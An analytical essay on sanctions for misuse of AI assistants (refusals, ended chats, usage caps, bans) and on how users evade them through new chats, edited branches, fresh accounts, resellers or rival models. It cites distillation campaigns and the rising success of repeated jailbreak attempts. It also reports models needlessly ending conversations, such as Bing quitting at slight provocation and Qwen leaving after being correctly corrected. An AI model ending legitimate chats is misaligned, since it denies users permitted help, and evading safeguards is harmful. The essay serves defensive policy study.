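# Ended chats, branching limits and account bans on AI assistants, and how well they hold against users who evade them

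## The sanctions, the ways round them, and what counts as success

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, forbid using them for harassment, fraud, weapons development or planning violence. Automated systems scan conversations for breaches, and human reviewers read some of the conversations they flag. A company that finds a breach can sanction the user. An interaction-level sanction affects only one conversation, for instance by ending it. An account-level sanction applies to the whole account and can be a warning, a temporary suspension or a permanent ban.

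Users can get round nearly all of these measures by opening a new chat, editing an earlier message, registering a new account, buying access from a reseller or moving to another company's model. Wikipedia, Reddit, Twitter and online games had the same problem long before chatbots existed, and researchers have measured evasion there far more often than at AI companies.

### From refusal to the police

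In *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021), the legal scholar Eric Goldman described dozens of penalties that internet services have imposed besides removing content. AI companies mostly rely on seven, which range roughly from mild to harsh.

| Sanction | What it acts on | How users answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One request | Rephrase, or ask another model |
| Warning | The account, as a notice | Carry on, or switch to a second account |
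| Ended conversation | One conversation | New chat, or a new branch of the old one |
| Usage limit | The account's volume of use | More accounts, or reseller access |
| Suspension | The account, for a time | Wait, or open a new account |
| Ban | The account, for good | New account, reseller access or another model |
| Report to police | The person | Nothing inside the service |

A branch is a new line of conversation that a user creates by editing or retrying an earlier message. Reseller access means using a model through a third party's accounts, without holding an account with the provider.

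Models differ a good deal in how they use even the mildest sanction. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 48 conversations each, in which a simulated user gave them harmless tasks and grew more insulting over five messages. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over, with no way to resume it, in half of its conversations. Claude Fable 5 never did this. It stepped back in 42 of 48, always saying that it was still available, and did visible work on the task in only seven. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44.

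The models only said they were leaving, and the experimenters sent the next message anyway. In four conversations a model announced its exit at the fourth message, and it did so again at the fifth in only one of them. In a locked chat, by contrast, the software accepts no further messages. Anthropic introduced this kind of lock in *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025), though the user can start another chat at once.

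Account-level sanctions begin with a warning, which OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes as a notice, not a suspension. Restrictions or permanent deactivation may follow if the violations continue. Usage limits come next. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, records in *Anthropic API usage policy* that Anthropic's enforcement clause used to mention throttling, suspending and terminating access, and now also mentions warning and limiting.

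Companies can skip the milder penalties. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists severity, legal requirements and past or repeat violations among the factors that decide the penalty. For violence, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review a flagged account in context, and the company aims to revoke access immediately if they find a bannable offence. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

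Elinor Ostrom, a political economist, found that communities that had managed shared resources successfully for a long time punished first offences lightly and repeat offences more severely. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) recounts that Kiesler and colleagues applied this idea to online communities, recommending graduated sanctions as both more legitimate and more effective. But graduated sanctions only work if somebody remembers the earlier offences. Everyone in a fishing village remembers them, but an AI service ties them to an account, so a user who opens a new one starts again at the mildest sanction.

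### Casual, persistent and organised users

Users differ in whether they bother to do that. There seem to be many casual offenders, who break a rule in passing, out of anger or curiosity, and have no particular plan to do it again. *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with a simulated online discussion, in which a bad mood and the sight of other people's trolling each made participants more likely to troll, and together doubled the probability. In data from a large news site, mood and the surrounding discussion explained trolling better than a person's own history of trolling.

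*Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks in discussions among Wikipedia's editors, also traced most attacks to people who attacked infrequently, but it found that moderators could still make significant progress by dealing with a fairly small number of frequent attackers. On Twitter, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) found that toxicity was heavily skewed across users, though a significant fraction of them had written at least some highly toxic tweets. The mix of offenders may well be different on AI assistants, because a private chat has no audience and no other trolls to imitate.

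A determined user is someone who keeps seeking the forbidden use after a sanction and will spend time or money to get it. The usual route is ban evasion, which means returning to the service through a new account. Researchers call the banned account the parent and its successor the child. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) compared parent accounts on Wikipedia with banned accounts that had no known successor. The typical parent account had been active for 18 days and made 15 edits before its ban, compared with four hours and three edits for the other group. The future evaders also swore less. They seem more like people pursuing a goal than vandals venting, although the data include only evaders whom moderators caught a second time and so miss the most careful ones.

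Organised users have staff, money and many accounts, so they can treat each account as disposable. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. The companies bought access from commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," Anthropic wrote.

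The same sanction can therefore work against some users and fail against others. Closing a chat may be enough to stop a casual user from misusing the assistant that evening. It delays a determined user by a few seconds and is unlikely to hinder a reseller with 20,000 accounts.

### Deterring, preventing and displacing

A sanction can work by deterrence or by prevention. It deters when the user could continue but decides not to, because the next penalty looks too severe or the warning was embarrassing. It prevents when the user still wants to continue but can't. Displacement is misuse that moves to another service or model instead of stopping.

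Most bans discourage evasion without fully preventing it. A banned user can regain equivalent access, but doing so takes time and money, and they lose their history. An identity check, which makes people prove who they are by document, phone, payment card or device, makes returning harder and, for some users, impossible.

Companies find these outcomes hard to tell apart because the banned account goes quiet in every case. OpenAI discovered one instance of displacement more or less by luck. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert influence operation against the Japanese prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. If the user had edited those reports elsewhere, the refusal would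 have appeared to stop the operation.

Some actors return to an AI service while also using others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that returned to ChatGPT and used it to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models.

A user who switches to another model isn't always as well off as before. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after the model's safeguards degraded its attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival company's leading model, expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic had kept them from using the model they wanted most but had not stopped the project.

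Removing opportunities for crime does not always displace it. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested the claim, once made about locks and street lighting, that determined people always find another way. They reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects that worked by removing opportunities and found displacement in 26 percent of 574 observations. In 27 percent, they found the opposite, a diffusion of benefit, where crime also fell in places or forms that the project had not targeted. These percentages are a poor guide to chatbots, though, because a burglar who meets a new lock has to find another house, whereas a chatbot user can open another AI model in a new browser tab.

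### Why counts of bans mislead

The figures that AI companies publish don't show why the number of bans changes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic had reported for the previous six months. The increase could mean more misuse, better detection, or more replacement accounts for people already banned.

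The total also combines very different kinds of bans. The grounds listed in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location. Some bans are false positives that affect innocent users. In the first half of 2026, 42,000 of 398,000 appeals succeeded, or about 11 percent, compared with about 3 percent in the previous half-year. Serious cases are very few by comparison. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year.

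A company can ban more accounts without reducing harm. Suppose one person sends ten harmful requests a week from each of ten accounts, and the company bans nine of them. It has removed 90 percent of the offending accounts, but if the person then sends all hundred requests from the tenth, the number of harmful requests is the same. If the person opens nine more accounts and loses those too, the ban count doubles to eighteen because the first bans did not stop the person. Something similar happened with Alibaba, which, according to Anthropic, used two main pools of fraudulent accounts to harvest Claude's reasoning. Anthropic banned the first pool, nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the second.

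Counting conversations has the same flaw. If an assistant refuses a user in four chats and answers in a fifth, the refusal rate is 80 percent even though the user got everything they wanted.

What matters is harmful use per person over time, compared with what would have happened without the sanction. Let $H(T)$ stand for one person's harmful uses during a period $T$, weighted by severity and added up over every account and every service. The effect of a sanction is then

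$$\text{effect} = E[H(T)\mid\text{no sanction}] - E[H(T)\mid\text{sanction}]$$

where $E$ denotes the average over the people concerned. Take someone who makes 100 harmful requests a month. After a ban they make 50 from a new account with the same company and 20 on a competitor's model. The banned account's log shows a fall of 100. If the company recognises the new account, it sees a fall of 50. The real fall is 30, and even that belongs to the ban only if the person would otherwise have kept up the old rate. If they were losing interest and would have dropped to 70 anyway, the ban achieved nothing. With casual offenders this is a serious worry, since moods pass by themselves.

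The measure is hard to obtain because somebody has to know which accounts belong to the same person. *The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (Lin and Misra, 2020) uses an example from advertising to show what goes wrong without that knowledge. One shopper sees two adverts and another sees four, but each buys one item, so advertising has no effect. Each shopper uses a phone and a computer. An analyst who mistakes the four devices for four people will find that adverts raise purchases if the shoppers buy on the device where they see the adverts, and lower purchases if they buy on the other one. In general, the direction of the error is unknown without further assumptions, and collecting more data doesn't remove the error.

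The one exception is an experiment that treats all of a person's devices with equal intensity. The estimate then shrinks by a factor equal to the number of devices, and the analyst can multiply it back up. Bans don't fit this exception because they fall on the accounts that misbehave most visibly, and the user then moves to the accounts that the company missed. Linking only some of the accounts is not a safe remedy either, since Lin and Misra found that partial matching often complicates the bias.

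Outside researchers are badly placed to link activity to a single user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, used Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, which identify users by login and cookies, and WildChat, a public collection of conversations. WildChat identifies users by little more than a scrambled IP address and a rough location, and the study treated its user-level results with caution. Two people in one place can share an address, as Niverthi and colleagues point out. The AI companies hold better identifiers, but each normally sees only its own service. Anthropic has gone some way towards targeting the right unit by trying to attribute resellers' accounts to a particular organisation and then act against the whole organisation, instead of banning the accounts one at a time.

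### Sanctions with other aims

A company may want a sanction to do more than reduce misuse. Anthropic developed Claude's ability to end chats mainly as a precaution for the model's welfare, in case it has any. Success then depends on how much abuse the model goes through in total, including any in the next chat.

When the aim is to protect other customers, success should be measured by how much the owners of stolen access keys lose. Resellers often run on keys stolen from legitimate businesses, and a company that shuts off a stolen key helps the key's owner even if the thief gets another the same day.

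A ban can also make a rule clear to users. OpenAI writes that most enforcement happens between the company and the user, "making clear they have crossed a line". Judging whether a ban succeeds at this would require asking users whether they understood the rule and thought the penalty fair, because even someone who evades the ban may have understood the rule.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) includes action against accounts among the measures it describes to meet European reporting rules. A company that wants to limit its liability needs to show that it had a process and acted on what it knew. Publishing the number of bans and appeals is a reasonable way to do this.

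## Ending a conversation

On 15 August 2025, Anthropic introduced a chat lock that works without a human moderator: Claude closes the conversation itself by calling a software tool. It may do this when a user has persisted with abuse or harmful requests through several refusals and attempts at redirection. Anthropic wants this to be a last resort, when there is no hope of a productive exchange. Claude may also close a chat if the user asks it to.

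*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) summarises the instructions on using Claude's tool for ending chats. Claude must give an explicit warning before using it. If the user asked for the chat to end, they must also confirm that they understand the closure is permanent. Claude must never use the tool where there is a possibility of suicide, self-harm, a mental health crisis or violence.

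Under that last rule, some of the most serious conversations stay open. Claude can keep talking to someone who seems about to hurt themselves or another person, but any sanction has to come from the company's reviewers.

Once Claude has used the tool, the user can't add messages to the end of the conversation. A bar at the bottom reads "Chat ended by Claude" and has buttons for sending feedback and starting a new chat. The user's other conversations are unaffected. The user can also start a new branch from an earlier point in the ended chat, which leaves out the refusals that came later. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long-running conversations that matter to them.

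Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice the feature, even when discussing very controversial subjects. It may also be hard to trigger on purpose. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a single informal attempt by its reporter to provoke an ending, in which Claude kept chatting. That result fits the instruction to treat the tool as a last resort.

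### The lock in 2026

At first only Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had the tool, and only in Anthropic's consumer chat apps. By October 2026 Anthropic was describing it as an ability of "Claude models" on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, its programming assistant, according to SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026). That description doesn't list the models or mention the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products, so people who use Claude through those products may never have a chat locked.

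There is now also a rule that the tool can enforce. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced changes that took effect on 12 November, and the *Usage Policy* now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The company means this for extreme cases in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reported that ordinary frustration and dark creative themes don't count.

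The announcement didn't go as far as some headlines, which presented the rule as a ban on users who bully Claude. Anthropic called Claude's ability to end chats the "primary enforcement mechanism", and Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, pointed out that the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning anyone for this. The policy doesn't rule out a ban either, because Anthropic's account-level sanctions apply to every rule in it. A person who torments Claude in many chats could in principle lose the account. Anthropic has not explained how many ended chats that would take, or whether it counts them at all. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, noted that it is also unclear how the company will tell frustration from cruelty.

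No other large company seems to have followed Anthropic in locking chats to protect the model. Microsoft's Bing Chat could end conversations before Claude could, but not for the model's welfare, and users complained that it did so too often. In tests by Guey and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it was ending conversations, but this didn't lock them.

### How often models leave

Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude uses the tool, according to *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026). The best substitute is a study by Ensign and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic and another of whom was on its fellows programme. They gave a range of models the option of leaving a conversation, which they call bailing, and counted how often the models took it. They offered the option in three ways.

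| Exit method | How the model leaves | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calls a software function | Cheap, few false exits | Model may forget it in a long conversation |
| Set phrase | Writes an agreed string of text | Cheap, works on models that can't use tools | Phrase can leak into ordinary answers |
| Direct question | Answers an inserted message asking if it wants to leave | Needs no standing instructions | Costly, more false exits, sensitive to the order of the options |

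The researchers used two collections of real conversations with OpenAI's models. WildChat holds a million chats from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs, and the researchers used a quarter of the roughly 410,000 in English. ShareGPT holds 95,000 chats that users had posted on a public website. The researchers ran three small or medium-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download, on these transcripts. At each user message, the model was given the conversation so far and could either reply or leave. The researchers counted a conversation once if the model left at any point.

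The models left between 0.28 and 32 percent of conversations, depending on the model and the exit method. Ensign and colleagues think these rates are too high, partly because the direct question produced false exits, which they put at 22 percent. The models were also reading another model's replies, which raised exit rates by as much as four times in a separate check. Part of the cause may be GPT-4's stock refusal, "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", since other models often left after seeing it. The researchers could not explain why, and the effect also appeared with transcripts from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose replies were more varied.

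After both corrections, the estimated range is 0.06 to 7 percent. The lower figures may be too low, because the researchers corrected for a fourfold distortion throughout, and that was the largest they saw. The range is too wide to predict how often any particular product would end a chat. It is probably a poor guide to Claude, which has to try redirection several times before ending a chat, because the models in the experiment did not have to.

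Abuse was only one of the reasons for leaving. The researchers classified the causes in all 8,319 WildChat conversations that one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, left when asked directly. Qwen left after harmful requests and insults, but also when a user correctly pointed out its mistake, apparently because it no longer treated its own answers as reliable. It also left after disgusting topics, role-play, or a user pretending to be the assistant, and sometimes after messages in capital letters or about writer's block. A company that locked a chat at every such exit would shut out many people who had done nothing wrong.

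To compare more models, Ensign and colleagues built BailBench, a test of 1,630 short prompts in 163 categories. They sampled each model's answer to each prompt ten times for every exit method. The median exit rate was 1.7 percent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 percent for Anthropic's and 3.9 percent for open-weight ones. About nine in ten of the prompts concern harmful requests. Each prompt is a single message, so BailBench leaves out users who keep insulting a model or repeating a request, the people Anthropic built its lock for.

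Models sometimes exited a conversation without having refused a request, in up to 13 percent of the replayed conversations. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what its training makes it refuse, lowered the refusal rate of two Qwen models but tended to raise their exit rate. These models exited without refusing on 0 to 2 percent of BailBench prompts when no jailbreak was used, and on up to 34 percent with one.

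This suggests that an exit option could stop some harmful requests that get past refusals, but the evidence has two weaknesses. For the tool and the set phrase, the researchers could not observe a refusal and an exit in the same answer, so they measured each separately and multiplied the probabilities. The jailbreak text also stayed in the conversation when the harmful request arrived, and because models sometimes leave in response to a jailbreak itself, they may have been reacting to it more than to the request. A model under Claude's instructions would also have to redirect the user first, and a jailbroken model might give the harmful answer before it could exit.

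These figures don't measure what users do after a model leaves, because the conversations in WildChat and ShareGPT had already ended, and the original models never left them. Among the conversations that the tested models left, the researchers found 728 about fish dying from farts. They suspect that one person wrote them all, which would show how persistent a user can be. If a lock had closed each of those chats, it would have been credited with 728 successes even though the same person kept coming back.

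### Blocks that last longer than the chat

Auren, a subscription app for personal growth built on Claude, has a stronger version of the exit. Its model can block a user from all their chats for a period the model chooses. Repeated or very serious infractions lead to longer blocks, up to a permanent one. According to a developer of the app cited by Ensign and colleagues, long blocks happened in testing only after abuse or serious breaches of the terms of service.

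A block of this kind starts in a conversation but applies to the whole account. This fixes the main weakness of Claude's lock, which a user can get around by opening a new chat. Auren also charges for a subscription, so a blocked user who wants to return has to sign up again and probably pay again, a deterrent that a free chatbot lacks.

A model's misjudgement can then harm the user much more. If Claude ends a chat because it mistakes distress for hostility, the user loses that chat but can start another. The same mistake on Auren could cut somebody off from an app they use for emotional support. Ensign and colleagues suggest starting with a timeout on a single chat and extending it to the whole account only if the behaviour continues. They also propose letting the model stay silent without closing the conversation, so that it can answer again once the user has calmed down or changed the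 subject. They didn't test either idea on users.

### What people do when a machine withdraws

The closest experiments on people's reactions involve robots and voice assistants. In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić and colleagues worked with a robot in a Japanese shopping mall where children blocked its way, insulted it and sometimes kicked or punched it. They built a statistical model to predict abuse and programmed the robot to move away before it began, which reduced the abuse in the mall.

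Shelly, a robot tortoise for groups of children, responds to friendly touch with lights and movement, and pulls its head and legs into its shell when a child hits it. *Designing Shelly* (Ku et al., 2018) tested several lengths of withdrawal and found that about 14 seconds reduced the hitting most. The children wanted the tortoise to come out again, and they had to leave it alone for a while before it would.

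Claude's lock lacks this link between better behaviour and the machine's return. A child playing with Shelly has to wait for the only tortoise there, whereas an abusive user can open a new chat with Claude at once, without apologising. The mall robot had other advantages over a chatbot, since it could physically leave and there were adults nearby. So the robot studies support the idea that withdrawal can reduce abuse, but mostly under conditions that don't hold when users can start a new chat. Auren's timed blocks are closer to Shelly's withdrawal because they make the user wait.

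In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) assigned 98 adults to insult, threaten or swear at three voice assistants in turn. One assistant avoided the abuse, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. Participants felt less angry and more guilty after the empathetic assistant than after either of the others. Avoidance is the style closest to ending a chat, so the result is mildly discouraging for that approach. But the participants were abusive on instruction, and the study measured their feelings afterwards, not whether they would be abusive again.

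### Does the lock spare the model?

Anthropic developed the feature mainly for Claude's possible welfare. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, it tested the model's preferences using its self-reports and behavior. Claude strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could. These reactions came mostly when users persisted after repeated refusals. Anthropic says it remains highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status.

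Exit behaviour is an uncertain guide to what a model prefers. Ensign and colleagues found that which prompts a model left on varied substantially with the exit method. The unexplained effect of GPT-4's stock refusal is another reason for caution, because it is hard to see why a model would want to get away from a polite sentence in a transcript. The researchers think the preferences can still matter despite the inconsistency, since people's stated preferences also shift with the wording of a question.

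Suppose that abuse does harm Claude. Whether the lock helps then depends on how often users start again. Say that Claude receives $k$ abusive messages before it ends a chat, and that after each ending the user opens another chat and repeats the abuse with probability $r$. The expected number of abusive messages is

$$k + kr + kr^2 + \dots = \frac{k}{1-r}$$

If a user would have sent $L$ messages without a lock, the lock reduces the total only when $r$ is below $1 - k/L$. For example, suppose each user would have sent 20 insults and Claude ends the chat after eight. If one user in five starts again after each lock, the average falls to ten. If three in five do, the average is 20, the same as without the lock. Above that rate the lock would increase the total, which could happen if being shut out provokes people. The last-resort rule reduces the lock's benefit to the model, because every new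 chat begins with another round of patient redirection.

This calculation assumes that an abusive message is equally bad wherever it falls in a conversation, which a defender of the lock could dispute. If distress builds up over a conversation, two chats of ten insults each may be easier to bear than one chat of twenty, because the second chat starts without the first in its context. The lock would then do the model some good even if the abusive user always came back.

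Another argument for the exit doesn't depend on totals. Ensign and colleagues describe it as a way of extending norms of voluntary consent to AI systems. Without an exit, a model that states a wish to leave still has to answer the next message. On this view, a user's return doesn't defeat the purpose, because the model can leave the second chat too. Similarly, a worker's right to walk away from an abusive customer is worth something even if the customer comes back the next day. The argument is reasonable if models are capable of consent, which nobody yet knows.

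### Does the lock reduce misuse?

The lock is a very weak barrier to misuse. A user needs only one click to get equivalent access back, and doesn't lose the conversation because branches stay open. The lock also normally closes a chat in which Claude has already refused several times, so a person looking for forbidden help loses a chat that wasn't providing it.

Some casual offenders will still stop, because an interruption and a clear sign that they have gone too far may be enough for an angry user.

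The lock could be more useful as a signal to the company. An ended chat means that a user persisted through several refusals and an explicit warning, which is stronger evidence of intent than a single bad request. The company could review accounts with several such endings. How well this would work depends on how rare and how accurate the endings are. At the corrected rates of Ensign and colleagues, a million conversations would produce between 600 and 70,000 exits. Reviewers could read 600 but would struggle with 70,000, many of them from users who had corrected a mistake or written in capitals. Claude's stricter instructions should make its endings rarer and more reliable, but Anthropic has not published figures that would let outsiders check this.

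No company appears to have published a reoffending rate for ended chats, meaning the share of users who return to the same abuse or the same request within a stated time. This rate should be easier to measure than the equivalent for bans, because a user whose chat has ended normally continues on the same account, where the company can see the next conversation, while a banned user returns under a new identity. Anthropic could let Claude end chats for a randomly chosen half of the users who reach that point and compare how much abuse each half commits over the following month. The comparison would miss people who moved to a second account or another company's model, but it would give an estimate of $r$. Anthropic calls the feature "an ongoing experiment" and has publicly asked for feedback from users whose chats ended unexpectedly.

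## Limits on length, editing and branching

Claude's lock closes only one branch of a conversation, because most assistants store a chat as a tree of messages rather than a list. The first message is the root, and when the user starts a new branch, the old one stays in place.

*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) gives formal definitions. The state of a conversation is an ordered sequence of messages, $S = \langle m_1, \dots, m_n \rangle$. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the state at one moment. A branch takes the checkpoint's messages, $S_C$, and adds new ones, $\Delta$, to the end:

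$$S_B = S_C \oplus \Delta$$

*ChatGraPhT* (2025) describes a prototype for branching conversations in which the model receives the messages from the start of the conversation to the new prompt, but none from other branches. Commercial assistants generally work the same way.

Suppose a user and an assistant exchange two harmless messages, $m_1$ and $m_2$. The user then makes a forbidden request ($m_3$), the assistant refuses ($m_4$), the user insists ($m_5$) and the assistant gives a warning ($m_6$). If the user continues the conversation, the model's input includes all six messages. If the user instead edits the request to $m_3'$, the input is only $\langle m_1, m_2, m_3' \rangle$. The refusal and the warning are on the other branch, so they don't affect the model's answer.

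A new chat removes $m_1$ and $m_2$ as well. If the assistant keeps notes about the user for later chats, only this stored memory carries over. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) studies how to detect misuse spread over several chats. It points out that memory would be an easy place to look for signs of misuse, but that harmful material can persist there too.

Companies encourage branching because people find it useful. Anthropic suggests in its help pages that users experiment with it. OpenAI went further in September 2025 by letting users copy a conversation up to a chosen message into a separate chat, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature*.

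### Locks, caps, waits and flags

A company that wants to limit fresh starts has several options.

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length cap | Very long chats | New chats | Long projects break off |
| Lock on the whole tree | Edits and retries anywhere in an ended chat | New chats, earlier copies | A mistaken ending destroys a long conversation |
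| Branch cap | Many retries of one message | New chats | Writers and programmers run out of retries |
| Waiting period | Quick, angry returns | Patient users, second accounts | A misjudged user has no assistant for a time |
| Flag carried into later chats | A clean start in a new chat | New accounts, other services | A wrong flag makes later answers more guarded |

Anthropic leaves branches open to protect long-running conversations, which seem to be rare. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, a 2023 post about Bing Chat, reports that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But locking every branch of an ended chat would hurt the wrong people most. Someone who has worked on a novel with Claude for months and then loses their temper would lose the whole working conversation, while someone who opened a chat to ask for something forbidden would lose only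 a few minutes of messages.

A cap on branching would hinder writers. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) grouped people's requests for stories into 24,291 trees, each containing variations on one prompt. The study's counts imply an average of about seven and a half revisions per tree, so a cap of five would interfere with ordinary work. The average excludes people who never revised a prompt, and a few heavy revisers may have raised it. People also ask for variations in separate chats, which a cap on one tree would miss even when nobody was trying to evade it.

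Some ChatGPT users have already run into a stricter limit. In *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, they complained that after an update they could edit only their latest message. The opening post, whose writer threatened to cancel their subscription, had 47 likes. In *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, another user thought the change was a bug, and someone replied with a link to OpenAI's help page on editing. In *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, a third user said they could no longer return to the old version of a chat after editing it. They had been keeping those versions as mementoes. Complaint threads attract unhappy people, so they don't show how many users minded the change. None of these users mentioned misuse as a reason for it.

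A waiting period probably works best on casual offenders, whose anger may pass within an hour. It has to cover the whole account, as Auren's timed blocks do, so it is a short suspension.

### What a cap on attempts prevents

Suppose each attempt at a forbidden request succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened in the attempts before it. The chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

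$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 2 percent, five attempts give a 9.6 percent chance of at least one success, and 50 attempts give 63.6 percent. A user limited to five attempts per chat can still make 50 by opening ten chats. To limit the total, the company has to count attempts per account or, better, per person.

A wait between chats delays users who keep trying but doesn't stop them from eventually succeeding. With five attempts per chat, a user needs an average of 10.4 chats to succeed once, so a one-day wait after each chat would add a little over nine days on average. A casual offender would give up long before then, but a determined user might not.

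Real attempts are rarely independent. At the extreme, if the model always gives the same answer to the same request, 50 attempts have the same 2 percent chance as one. In a more realistic mixture, nine requests in ten would never succeed and the tenth would succeed 20 percent of the time on each attempt, so the average would still be 2 percent. Five attempts would then produce a success for 6.7 percent of requests, and 50 attempts for 10 percent. Cutting a user from 50 attempts to five would prevent 85 percent of the successes if attempts were independent, but only a third in the mixture.

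Experiments suggest something like the mixture. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that the average success rate at getting past models' safeguards rises with repeated attempts, and that the negative logarithm of this rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. The rate therefore approaches 100 percent much more slowly than the formula predicts for a single value of $p$. This can happen when requests differ widely in difficulty, because the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones keep failing for longer.

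Correlation between attempts can also help the user. Someone who learns from each refusal has a higher $p$ on the next attempt, so the formula understates their chances. A cap per person would work better against that user than the mixture suggests, because it would block their later attempts, which are more likely to succeed.

### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft tried both length caps and automatic endings on Bing Chat, which it released to a group of testers in February 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that most responded positively, but the chatbot insulted some and professed its love to others. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* traced such problems to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers outside its intended tone. Microsoft attributed this partly to very long sessions confusing the model.

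On 17 February, Microsoft limited each chat to five turns, a turn being one question and one reply, and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. This served Microsoft's purpose because it removed the history that was confusing the model, but a cap per chat is weak against misuse because the user can start again in a new chat.

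CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI has admitted its safeguards are more reliable in short conversations than in long ones. A length cap can still improve safety by stopping a user from gradually weakening those safeguards over hundreds of messages, even if it does nothing about repeated short attempts.

Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that the caps drew a backlash on social media. Microsoft relaxed them four days after imposing them. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, it explained that many users wanted longer chats back and that only a handful of cases had prompted the limits. Huculak's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat is testing 200 daily turns and 20 in-session turns* recorded further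 increases through March. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* covered the rise in June.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per chat | Turns per day | Chance of one success in a day at $p$ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | 63.6% |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | 70.2% |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | 91.1% |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 | 95.2% |
| 26 March | 20 | 200 | 98.2% |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | 99.8% |

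The last column applies the formula to the daily cap and treats every turn as an independent attempt. This overstates the user's chances, because later turns in a chat come after the model has already refused. Even so, under the strictest daily cap Microsoft tried, a persistent user would have had a good chance of succeeding within a day or two.

By September the cap hardly affected ordinary users. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote, "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously," in a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. He described the limit as mostly a way to slow down bots and remind people to start a new chat when they changed the subject.

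Bing could also end a chat before it reached the cap. Ensign and colleagues found that this happened either because an automated classifier had classified a message as unacceptable or because the model had been instructed to stop responding when it was in a confrontation with the user. They think users found the endings too frequent because Microsoft mainly wanted to avoid controversial output. OnMSFT quoted a Reddit user who complained that Bing would end a conversation "at the slightest provocation".

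Microsoft acknowledged in its April 2023 *Bing Preview Release Notes* that Bing sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily, and said this should now happen less often. Parakhin posted a chart showing a more than threefold drop in the worst category of unnecessary endings. Search Engine Roundtable asked which category that was but got no answer.

Bing's history shows how quickly a limit on all users can meet opposition. Microsoft's own data suggested that five turns were enough for the vast majority of users, but the company still relaxed the limit within days. The history can't show how much misuse the limits prevented, because Microsoft was trying to control an erratic model.

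### Tracking risk across conversations

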